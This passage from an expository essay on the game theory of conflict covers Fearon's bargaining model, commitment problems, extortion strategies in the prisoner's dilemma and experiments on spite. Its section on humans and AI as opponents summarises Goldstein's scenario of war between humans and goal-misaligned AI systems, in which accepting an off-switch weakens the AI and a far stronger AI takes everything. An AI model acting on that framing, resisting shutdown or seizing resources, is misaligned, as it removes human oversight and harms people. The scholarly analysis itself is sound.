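However, not every disagreement of this kind is rational. Two perfect reasoners with the same information should arrive at the same probability. If generals reach different conclusions from the same evidence because the problem is too complicated for them, they disagree because their reasoning is limited. Fearon suspects that such limits may explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders in a crisis should often treat an opponent's firmness as a sign that they had underestimated its army, and he knows of no clear case in which they did. Of the wars his account explains, greater intelligence would most plausibly prevent those caused by limited reasoning.

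Uncertainty about strength is also harder to bargain around than uncertainty about costs. If A and B agree on the odds, a 60–40 split is better for both than war, whatever war would cost them. A gambles in the example because it is free to try for more. If B secretly knows that it is stronger than it looks, 40 may be too little to keep it from fighting, and a weak B would claim to be strong to get a larger share. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, confirm that uncertainty about costs may be relatively harmless, while uncertainty about strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. They also prove that, under weak conditions, no form of crisis bargaining with voluntary agreements has an equilibrium in which the risk of war is zero.

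### The general result on bargaining with secrets

The best-known theorem about private information in bargaining, from Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), concerns an ordinary sale between a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within its range, and the ranges overlap. Either party may walk away if they expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

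For example, suppose that the seller's and buyer's values for an object are each equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100 pounds. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, which Myerson and Satterthwaite take from earlier work, a seller who values the object at 40 pounds asks for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48. They don't trade, and they lose the 20 pounds they could have shared.

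No other procedure does better on average. The best possible procedure completes a sale only if the buyer values the object at least 25 pounds more than the seller does. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales therefore never happen, but these are the least valuable ones, so the loss is about 16 per cent of the total possible gain. An outsider could make full efficiency possible with a subsidy, but it would have to average about 17 pounds per negotiation, which is as much as the two parties together would gain on average if every worthwhile sale happened.

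According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, the loss occurs because both parties need a reward for being honest about their values, and the gains from trade are too small to pay for both rewards. The theorem assumes that buyer and seller already play as well as they can, so making them more intelligent would not remove the loss. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) still treats the theorem as the starting point for work on more complicated deals.

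The impossibility result has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give one in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, and neither side has a reason to lie about its value. But if every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, full efficiency is impossible.

### A rival that is getting stronger

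Two states can also go to war when neither has any secrets. Suppose the prize is now worth 100 a year for two years, and whoever wins a war keeps it for the remaining time. A war still costs each side 10. A would win a war this year with probability 0.2, but A is growing stronger, and next year the probability will be 0.6.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, and A can expect 30. If B waits, next year will look like the opening example, in which war is worth 30 to B, so A can keep 70 and leave B 30. Even if A gives up the whole prize this year, B gets only 130 from peace, so it attacks.

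Both would have preferred a treaty that gave B 80 in each year, for a total of 160 to B and 40 to A. But next year A will be able to reduce B's share to 30 without a fight, and the treaty cannot stop it. B can predict this without any doubt about A's motives. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

In Fearon's own version, the prize is worth 1 in every period and the dispute continues indefinitely. A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂ after the first period and then stays there. B attacks at the start if

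δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*B(1 − δ)².

Patience makes war more likely here, because a higher δ makes B care more about the years in which A will be strong. Suppose A's chance of winning begins at 0.5 and a war costs B a tenth of one period's prize. At δ = 0.5, B would not attack however strong A was going to become. At δ = 0.9, B attacks if A's chance is about to rise to 0.56. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a high δ made cooperation possible.

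A may be able to preserve peace by giving away part of its new strength or limiting its own growth. Fearon points out that European powers sometimes did something similar when states that gained territory allowed their rivals compensating gains. He also thinks preventive motives only partly explain the outbreak of war in 1914. Fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

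Sometimes a concession itself changes the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded that Finland give up some small islands, which Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

### Striking first

Promises are also hard to keep when surprise gives a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. Attacking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. A peaceful split would have to give them at least 110 in total to keep both from attacking, but the prize is only 100. In general, no stable split exists when attacking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined cost of the war as a share of the prize, which is 20% here.

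Fearon compares the problem of first-strike advantages to two gunfighters who would both like to live in peace, but would each shoot the other in the back given the chance. Repeated encounters do not help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, because the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks they more likely narrow the bargaining range and so make the other bargaining problems worse.

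### A prize that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem impossible to share, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Suppose the throne is worth 100 to each side, and that A can expect 50 from war and B can expect 30. Whichever side goes without the throne in a peaceful settlement gets nothing, so it would rather fight.

A lottery would solve this in theory. If A wins the draw with probability 0.6, the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to war. But after the draw the loser has nothing and can still fight. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. Fearon had already doubted that many prizes are indivisible, because states can pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. He cites mafia bosses who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families, which suggests that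 such arrangements can sometimes work even without courts to enforce them.

### Incompatible commitments

Fearon assumes that if rational states can reach a good equilibrium, they will. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Martin and DiGiovanni, drops this assumption. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broadly human abilities or better. Clifton models such agents as expected-utility maximisers, meaning that they choose whatever has the best average result by their own values and probabilities. Conflict between them is inefficient if some other outcome would have been better for all of them by those same values. The list of possible causes has six entries:

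- **Private information** that an agent cannot disclose or has no incentive to disclose.
- **Inability to commit** to a cooperative outcome.
- **An indivisible prize**, when the agents have no way to settle the matter by lottery.
- **A bad equilibrium** that the agents settle into although a better one is available.
- **Miscoordination**, when agents each hope for an efficient outcome but make choices that do not fit together.
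- **Fear of punishers**, when an agent refuses to cooperate because it suspects that the other punishes cooperators.

Clifton argues informally that this list is complete except for a few implausible cases. The argument relies partly on the commitment theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which applies when the agents have full information. Clifton thinks agents are unlikely to settle into a bad equilibrium, but most of the higher-scoring students in the 0.5 sessions of Proto and colleagues did. The list leaves out conflicts that are efficient for the agents themselves, for instance because one of them values harm to the other.

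The most troubling kind of miscoordination involves *incompatible commitments*. In the earlier example, A and B would normally split a prize of 100 by 60–40. Suppose each can secretly bind itself to fight unless it gets nearly all of the bargaining range. If A commits, it demands 69, which leaves B 31, slightly more than the 30 B expects from war. If B commits, it demands 49. A's result comes first in the table.

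| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 60, 40 | 51, 49 |
| **A binds itself** | 69, 31 | 50, 30 |

If A makes a binding threat and B doesn't, A gains 9. If B has made one too, A loses only 1 compared with giving in. So A should make the threat unless it thinks B is more than 90 per cent likely to make one, and the same is true for B. If each thinks the chance is one half, both make the threat and they go to war, even though each knows the other's strength and what it would lose in a war, and both keep their word. They fight because both can make binding threats. If neither could, they would split the prize 60–40.

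### What greater capability would change

AI systems might be much better than states at disclosing information and making promises. Clifton suggests that an AGI could give its counterpart a copy of itself to inspect. Two AGIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the examples above, a low-cost B could prove that its costs were low, and A would be better off paying B 31 for the proof than ending up at war. A growing A could bind itself to leave B 80 a year. The loser of the lottery would have to accept the result. The claim that more capable agents would find the better outcome is most plausible for conflicts like these.

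Clifton doubts that these methods would be ready in time or work in every case. Building a more transparent successor might be slow, and an AI that spent time on it could fall behind its rivals. AI systems might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another. Some facts may be too complicated to disclose. If the only way to learn how willing another civilisation is to fight is to run vast simulations of it, both sides may lack the resources to get a reliable answer.

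Better disclosure and stronger promises would not rule out incompatible commitments, because agents may still have to commit before they know what others have done. Conditional commitments could help. Two agents could each promise that if their demands clash, they will try another bargaining procedure before they fight. But both would have to make this promise before the clash.

Better information may make war more likely if it is still imperfect. In the earlier example where B's war costs are uncertain, if the chance of a high cost is 0.3, A offers 30 and there is never a war. Suppose A then gets spies who correctly report whether B's costs are high or low 80 per cent of the time. When they report high costs, they are right about 63 per cent of the time (0.24 out of 0.38), so A offers nothing. In 14 per cent of all cases, they wrongly report high costs and war follows. A's average result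 still improves from 70 to 74.4, so a sensible A would hire the spies. If the spies were always right, the risk of war would return to zero.

Clifton makes a similar point about commitments. If threats become somewhat more credible, agents may make them more often, and the losses from the threats they carry out could outweigh the gains. The evidence is thin, since Clifton cites only unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. But *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013) describes a related effect among states. The risk of war discourages states from starting disputes, so institutions that make war less likely may encourage them to start more disputes and to arm for them.

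### Humans and AI as opponents

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. In his account, neither side needs to be malicious for war to break out. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, each can expect 40 per cent of the resources from fighting, so any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs could still fail to agree on a split, for three reasons.

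One reason humans and AI systems might go to war is that they disagree about who would win. Benchmark scores do not translate into chances of victory, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Humans also have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions, and the two sides might analyse the same evidence very differently. Goldstein expects many humans to be overconfident because they do not take AI systems seriously as agents.

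AI systems are also likely to grow more powerful, perhaps in sudden jumps. This gives humanity a reason to attack early, like B in the two-year example. Many possible compromises would also shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who let an AI improve itself will face a stronger opponent later.

Finally, Goldstein worries that the two sides could not keep a war limited. Human enemies often hold back at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and each expects the other to do the same. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return for the AI systems sparing human ones.

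His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they have more to lose from war. He also considers giving them a territory, such as Antarctica.

Some of his reasons are weaker than others. Fearon would count overconfidence, and drawing different conclusions from the same evidence, as failures of reasoning, so more capable parties might overcome them. Goldstein models the problem of keeping a war limited as a stag hunt, in which each side does best to limit the war if it expects the other to do so. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve such a problem if coordination were the only difficulty, because they could just talk. A shared language might therefore replace many of the missing boundaries, although agreement would still be hard if the two sides had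 nothing similar to exchange.

The argument from growing power is better, because it works even if both sides reason perfectly. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon which suggests that rational states can often bargain their way through gradual shifts in power, so sudden jumps would be the greater danger. But if AI systems improve as quickly as Goldstein fears, they may spend little time at roughly human-level power, and his model may not apply for long.

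Goldstein excludes much stronger systems because the damage from conflict shrinks as one side pulls ahead, and he compares them to people stepping on anthills. Suppose an AI would win a war with probability 0.99, and the war would do damage worth 1 to the AI but still 10 to humanity. The AI would insist on at least 98 of the 100 at stake. Humanity would expect to lose 9 by fighting, so it would be better off letting the AI take everything.

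## Extortion that pays

When the weaker side would lose less by giving in than by fighting, the stronger side can take what it wants without a fight. Extortion relies on this, but the extortioner doesn't have to be stronger. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same choices and the same power to punish. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one of them can still average more than the 3 points a round that each would get from mutual cooperation, by holding the other well below 3. The pair's total falls while the extortioner gains, which makes this the strongest counterexample to the inference from "value was lost" to "the agent was foolish".

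### How Ann sets the terms

Ann and Bob play for 5, 3, 1 and 0 points as before, over so many rounds that only their averages matter. Each can secure about 1 point a round by always defecting, so anything above 1 is a surplus. Ann wants her average surplus to be 3 times Bob's. Press and Dyson call this multiple the *extortion factor*.

She needs to remember only the previous round, which determines her chance of cooperating in the next one. These are the chances that Press and Dyson give for a factor of 3:

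| Previous round | Ann's surplus | Bob's surplus | Ann's surplus minus 3 × Bob's | Ann's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only Ann cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 | −1 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column measures how far the round missed Ann's target. The last column is 1 if Ann has just cooperated, or 0 if she has just defected, plus one twenty-sixth of the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is 1 − 4/26 = 22/26. Ann becomes less cooperative after a round that was too good for Bob and more cooperative after one that was too good for her.

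Ann's rate of cooperation has to stay between 0 and 1, so in the long run these adjustments average zero. The fourth column must then average zero too, which means that Ann's average surplus is exactly 3 times Bob's. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a proof along these lines that makes no assumption about how Bob plays. Press and Dyson call such strategies *zero-determinant strategies* because their own proof makes a determinant, a number calculated from a grid of other numbers, equal zero.

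If Bob always cooperates, Ann cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. She gets 3 points in each of those rounds and 5 in each of the other four, an average of about 3.73. Bob gets 3 points when she cooperates and 0 when she doesn't, an average of about 1.91. If he cooperates at random half the time, she averages 2.56 and he averages 1.52. If he always defects, both average 1. Bob therefore does best by cooperating in every round, although Ann gains three points for each extra point he earns this way.

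Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against an opponent who remembers only one round. For any strategy that uses a longer history, some strategy that uses only one round does at least as well against that opponent.

### What the pair loses

Compared with mutual cooperation, Ann gains 0.73 points a round and Bob loses 1.09, so their total falls from 6 to 5.64. But no pattern of play would be better for both, because Bob can get more only if Ann exploits him less often. The result is therefore Pareto efficient, like the one-sided raid in the village game.

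Here too, a side payment would help both. If they always cooperated and Bob paid Ann 0.9 a round, she would get 3.9 and he would get 2.1. But the rules don't allow payments, so Ann hasn't overlooked anything.

If Ann demanded more, with an extortion factor of 5, she would get 3.94 and a fully cooperative Bob would get 1.59. But she cannot average more than about 4.33, however high she sets the factor. Raising it also lowers Bob's best score towards 1, which he can get without cooperating at all, so she has to leave him some reason to comply even if she doesn't care how he does.

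### Which opponents give in

Press and Dyson expect extortion to work on an opponent who adjusts his play to raise his own score and never thinks about Ann's. In their simulations, Bob made small changes that increased his score, and every run ended with Ann getting the most her strategy allowed. They did not prove that this always happens.

If Bob realises that Ann can change her strategy, he can also refuse to cooperate in the hope that she will lower her demand. Refusing lowers his score by 0.91 points a round and hers by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But if Ann has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, refusing gains Bob nothing.

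Ann also does badly against another extortioner. If each insists on a surplus 3 times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so they get 1 point each, as if they had always defected.

Two extortioners who are still learning can do better. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play 100-round games. A network trained first against many random strategies learned to adapt to its opponent during a game. They then froze this network and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort it. When they trained two of these extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and each could still be influenced.

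Greater skill at learning led to extortion in one pairing and cooperation in the other. Networks that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, so the variety of opponents also mattered.

### Why extortion doesn't spread

Extortion also fares badly when successful strategies spread through a population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who tend to copy whoever is earning more, and found that extortion did well only in populations of about 10 players or fewer. As extortion becomes more common, extortioners meet each other more often and earn nothing from those meetings.

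Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a different kind of zero-determinant strategy does much better. When the pair falls short of the mutual cooperation payoff, a *generous* player ensures that her own shortfall is larger than her opponent's. She can never outscore her opponent, but two generous players each get the full mutual cooperation payoff. Populations of 100 that started with extortion strategies evolved towards generous ones. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy that remembers one round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

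To resist replacement in a large population, even a generous player must make sure that an uncooperative opponent loses at least about half as much as she does.

The simulations show which strategies spread, not whether one extortioner profits from one victim. The main problem for extortioners is having to face each other, and some never do. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled this with two separate populations, hosts and the microbes that live inside them. Adapting more slowly than the microbes gave the hosts an advantage. They evolved to extort the microbes, and in one simulation they took more than 90 per cent of the surplus.

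### How people respond

Human victims are less compliant than Press and Dyson's simulated Bob. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against a computer program, with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. The program played a strongly extortionate strategy (factor 3), a mildly extortionate one (factor 1.5), or one of two generous strategies.

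The extortionate programs beat their opponents, as they were mathematically bound to, but earned less than the generous programs, which lost to theirs. Strong extortion earned 19.2 cents a round and mild extortion 20.8, while the generous strategies earned 23.5 and 23.7. Strong extortion would have earned about 37 cents if the students had always cooperated, but they cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortion, compared with 67.7 per cent against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity.

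A student who resisted strong extortion by cooperating 10 per cent less lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. This is spiteful by the definition used here, but it may have come from a wish for fairness. More than half of the students said that equality had affected their decisions. Cooperating less could also have been a sensible attempt to change the behaviour of an opponent who, for all the students knew, was another student.

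Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested whether people give in to extortion once they know that their opponent is a machine, in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They ran the strong extortion and strong generosity programs against 256 students in China, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew their opponent was a computer. The students who knew and played 500 rounds gradually gave in to extortion, with their cooperation rising from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100.

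In that setting, extortion averaged 2.94 points a round and generosity 2.26. In the last 60 rounds extortion averaged 3.13, more than players earn from mutual cooperation. It profited from students who had learned to maximise their own earnings against a machine. Extortion had this advantage only when students knew they faced a computer and played more than 60 rounds. The two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds against students who knew, and generosity earned more against students who did not know, however long they played.

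### Threats and the game of Chicken

So far the extortioner has had to keep punishing her victim, which lowers the total. A threat can do less damage, because someone whose threat works never has to carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the game of Chicken illustrates it simply. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The numbers below are examples, with Ann's result first.

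| | Bob swerves | Bob keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Ann keeps going** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, Bob does best to swerve if his opponent won't. Ann therefore wins if she can convince him that she will keep going. Saying so is not enough, because Bob knows that if he also kept going, she would rather swerve and lose 1 than crash and lose 10.

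Suppose Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Bob can see it. Bob must now choose between losing 1 and losing 10, so he swerves. Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 1, so the total is 0, the highest in the table. Her successful threat therefore harms Bob without lowering the total, as a theft by Cipolla's perfect bandit would.

The threat is still risky, since Bob may not see Ann throw out her wheel, or may have thrown out his own, making their commitments incompatible. If both would otherwise swerve, Ann gains from the threat only if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11.

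Schelling's examples show why a known inability to reason or back down can be an advantage. If a man at your door says he will stab himself on the porch unless you give him 10 dollars, he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because you are more likely to believe him. Someone who cannot understand threats also has an advantage, because threatening him is pointless. In these cases intelligence in the everyday sense, the ability to follow an argument, is a handicap. An agent that is intelligent in the sense used here, skilled at achieving its goals, might therefore give up some of its freedom to reconsider, provided that the other side finds out in time.

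People and firms already do this in ordinary life. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of quotations from the book, includes his remark that a firm which hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency makes itself unavailable to hear the debtors' pleas. Ann makes herself unavailable in the same way when she goes to lunch.

Victims can also bind themselves. In the same selection, he points out that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. If Bob would go to prison for paying, a blackmailer who knows this gains nothing by threatening him.

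The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a similar penalty. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns the most points by offering a fair split. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that against one such strategy, with the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's, the higher the extortion factor, the more the extortioner loses. Bob can therefore push Ann towards a fair split if he sticks to an unbending strategy and she adapts hers.

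### When extortion is the intelligent choice

Suppose Ann can either cooperate with a willing Bob for 3 points a round or try to extort him with a factor of 3. If he gives in, she gets 3.73 points a round, and if he refuses completely, she gets 1. Extortion is better only if she is more than about 73 per cent sure he will give in. She would have done better to cooperate with the students in Kiel and Hamburg.

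An extortioner's chances improve if her victims would lose too much by refusing. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one student play a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two others. In some groups, this student could also replace one of the two every ten rounds with a third, who earned nothing while waiting. The others could not replace anyone or leave.

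Hilbe and colleagues counted the central player as an extortioner if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made cooperation profitable for them. Of the 29 central players who could replace their partners, 13 were extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 who could not. Those 13 earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while the other 16 earned 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 in the groups without an extortioner. The few partners who resisted were usually soon replaced.

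The two sides' combined earnings were only about 1 cent lower with an extortioner, so almost all of what the other players lost went to the extortioner. Extortioners earned less than the 30 cents that constant mutual cooperation would have paid them, but most groups were far from that. Because the extortioners chose to extort, they may also have differed from the other central players in ways that affected their earnings.

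Reputation matters when future partners can refuse to deal with an extortioner. If Ann's record left her with no partner, and so no points, in a fifth of all rounds, her average score would fall from 3.73 to just under 3, and she would have done better to cooperate. An extortioner who deals with strangers once, or whose victims have nowhere else to go, does not lose points this way.

She also needs to avoid her equals. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort one another, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

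Extortion can be the most effective way for an agent to get what it wants when the victim cannot refuse, nobody can retaliate and others do not hear about it. A more intelligent agent would be better at recognising such an opportunity, but whether it takes the opportunity depends on its goals. In the replacement experiment, the great majority of central players said they knew how strong their position was, yet 16 of the 29 who could replace their partners did not extort them.

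## Spite: paying to make someone else worse off

An extortioner hurts her victim to get something out of him, and would be just as happy to get it without hurting him. A malicious agent wants the harm itself and may be willing to accept a loss to cause it. Taken literally, "malice is unintelligent" is a claim about only this second kind of agent.

### What harm is worth to a malicious agent

Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 pounds each, and Ann can destroy 4 of Bob's pounds by giving up 1 of her own. If she cares only about her own money, she will leave his alone. Now suppose she wants to maximise her own money minus α times Bob's, where α measures how malicious she is. Destroying his 4 pounds costs her 1 and is worth 4α to her, so she gains whenever α is above 0.25. In general, harm is worth paying for when α is higher than the price of destroying one pound.

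At α = 0.5, leaving Bob alone is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to Ann, and harming him is worth 9 − 3 = 6. Harming him cuts their total money from 20 pounds to 15, so the act is wasteful in money terms. But Ann chose the option that served her goal better, and anyone who calls this unintelligent is criticising the goal. More intelligence would probably make things worse for Bob, because if Ann found a way to destroy 10 of his pounds for 1 of hers, harming him would be worth it to her at any α above 0.1.

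The argument is stronger if Ann and Bob can make a deal. Each pound that Bob pays Ann is worth 1 + α to her, because she gains a pound and he loses one. At α = 0.5, she would rather take any payment above two-thirds of a pound than destroy 4 of his pounds, and he would rather pay anything up to 4 than lose them. Some payment suits them both however large α is, because burning Bob's money costs Ann something and taking it doesn't. But after he has paid, she would still gain by destroying 4 of the pounds he has left, so this deal also needs a binding promise.

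Malice can also be self-defeating when both sides have it. If Bob has the same α of 0.5 and the same power to destroy, the outcomes are worth this much to them, with Ann's value first:

| | Bob refrains | Bob destroys |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann refrains** | 5, 5 | 1.5, 6 |
| **Ann destroys** | 6, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up worse off by their own malicious standards. If they play repeatedly, the threat of permanent retaliation can deter both from doing harm at any discount factor above about 0.29, so patient and intelligent people who wish each other harm may still leave each other alone. The threat stops working at α = 1, because each then cares only about the difference between their payoffs, and mutual destruction leaves that difference unchanged.

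### Burning other people's money

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports a 1998 experiment that tested whether people would pay to harm strangers. The researchers put 116 people at Warwick University, mostly students, into anonymous groups of four. Each group first played a betting game. Two players in each group, picked by alphabetical order of surname, had more money to bet with and then received a gift, and everyone in the group knew this. By the end of this stage, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

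Each player could then destroy ("burn") any amount of the others' money. This cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session. The players made this decision only once, and nobody could gain money by it.

Even so, 62.5 per cent of them burned, and the average player lost nearly half their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to put most people off. People destroyed less at that price, but the proportion who burned did not clearly fall, and the average player spent almost 15 per cent of their own earnings on burning. Confusion doesn't explain much of this. In some sessions the experimenters repeated out loud that burning could not earn anyone money, and 58 per cent of the players there who seemed to understand the experiment still burned.

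A price of 25 pence matches Ann's case, so malice alone would explain paying it only in people with an α above 0.25. But the players had other motives too. Most burned the richest other player's money at least as heavily as everyone else's. Players who had received no gift burned gifts much more heavily than winnings from bets, which suggests that they minded the unfairness. Some favoured players expected an attack, and one wrote afterwards that he had burned the others' money first because he knew he was "going to be fried by the other players".

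In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed this last reason by carrying out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random after everyone had decided. If your decision is carried out, nobody else's is, so you have nothing to retaliate for. Almost half of the players still burned other players' money, and they eliminated about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

### When there is nothing unfair to correct

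In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) designed a "joy-of-destruction" game to remove unfairness as a motive. Forty students at Tilburg University earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements, and all had the same expected earnings. Each student had the same anonymous partner throughout and, after each round, could destroy up to 80 cents of that partner's money for free.

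In one version, partners could see what the other had done, and students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions. In the other, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so a victim usually could not tell who was responsible, and students destroyed money in 39.4 per cent of decisions. Students whose earnings were below their partner's expected earnings were no more destructive than the rest, which is evidence against envy as the motive.

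However, these students paid nothing to destroy money, so what they did was not spiteful by the definition used here. Even the slightest malice, or boredom, would be enough to make someone destroy money for free.

In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Abbink and Herrmann charged people for destroying a partner's money. According to a review by Jeon and Mago, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (2026), each unit spent destroyed five of the partner's, so someone acting from malice alone would need an α above 0.2 to pay. When the loss could have been blamed on chance, 25.8 per cent of people destroyed money, compared with 10 per cent when it could not. This version had only one round, so nobody had to fear retaliation. The people who held back when their victim would know must have cared about something else, such as how they looked to the victim or to themselves.

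### Malice or fear

Jeon and Mago report that 56 per cent of the players who destroyed their partner's money in Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, and 86 per cent in the open one, expected their partner to do the same to them. Destroying the partner's money did not protect their own, since both players' decisions took effect anyway, but they may have felt justified in harming someone they expected to harm them.

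In other games a first strike does protect the attacker. Jeon and Mago describe one by Abbink and de Haan in which a player could pay to "deactivate" a partner, wiping out the partner's earnings and their ability to strike back. The rate of destruction was 77.8 per cent when both players had this power and zero when only one did. Simunovic and colleagues found a similar gap in a one-round game, where about half struck when both could and 4 per cent when only one could. When the researchers added a purely defensive option, most of those who had struck before chose it instead. These players are more like Fearon's two gunfighters than the malicious Ann.

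But fear does not explain all the destruction. Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5 per cent of people destroyed someone else's money even though nobody could destroy theirs, and Chowdhury and colleagues found 11 per cent. Destruction was free in the second study, so its result may reflect only slight malice or boredom. These one-sided games suggest that between almost nobody and about one person in seven will harm a stranger they have no reason to fear, who is no richer than they are and has not wronged them.

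The overall rates are higher because they mix these motives. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants, in which people could reduce others' earnings but could not gain money by doing so. Participants did this about 30 per cent of the time, and destroyed about a fifth of what they could have. The rate was 34 per cent in joy-of-destruction games and 23 per cent in money-burning games like Zizzo and Oswald's. In these two kinds of game, people destroyed money less often when they had to pay to do it. Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that journals favoured studies with high rates.

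The averages combine studies with very different results, and small changes in the setting can have a big effect. Jeon and Mago cite an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which destruction fell almost to zero when the instructions described the money as the group's common property. In another experiment, 22 per cent of people destroyed money, but nobody did when the players had hugged beforehand. *Nastiness in Groups*, by Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, found that people were more willing to pay to harm others when they decided as part of a group. According to Jeon and Mago, the rate rose from roughly 4 to 13 per cent, mainly because nobody felt individually responsible.

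A fixed α can't explain results like these. People seem to have a weak and changeable taste for harming others, which guilt or the presence of a witness usually restrains. Their choices are also hard to describe as a mistake about means, because they knew what they were paying and what the payment would do.

### How natural selection can favour spite

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1970 that evolution does not always remove a tendency to make oneself worse off in order to harm others. This is because natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal has compared with its competitors.

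If four unrelated animals each have 10 young competing for a fixed number of nesting places, each family can expect a quarter of the places. An animal that gives up 1 of its young to destroy 4 of a rival's then has 9 of the remaining 35, or 25.7 per cent. It has fewer young but a larger share of the next generation. With five families, the same act leaves its share unchanged at 20 per cent, and with more than five, its share falls.

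The two bystanders do even better because they gave up nothing. Each one's share rises from 25 to 28.6 per cent. This helps explain why spite that requires a sacrifice should be rare, since in a large population nearly all of the benefit goes to others.

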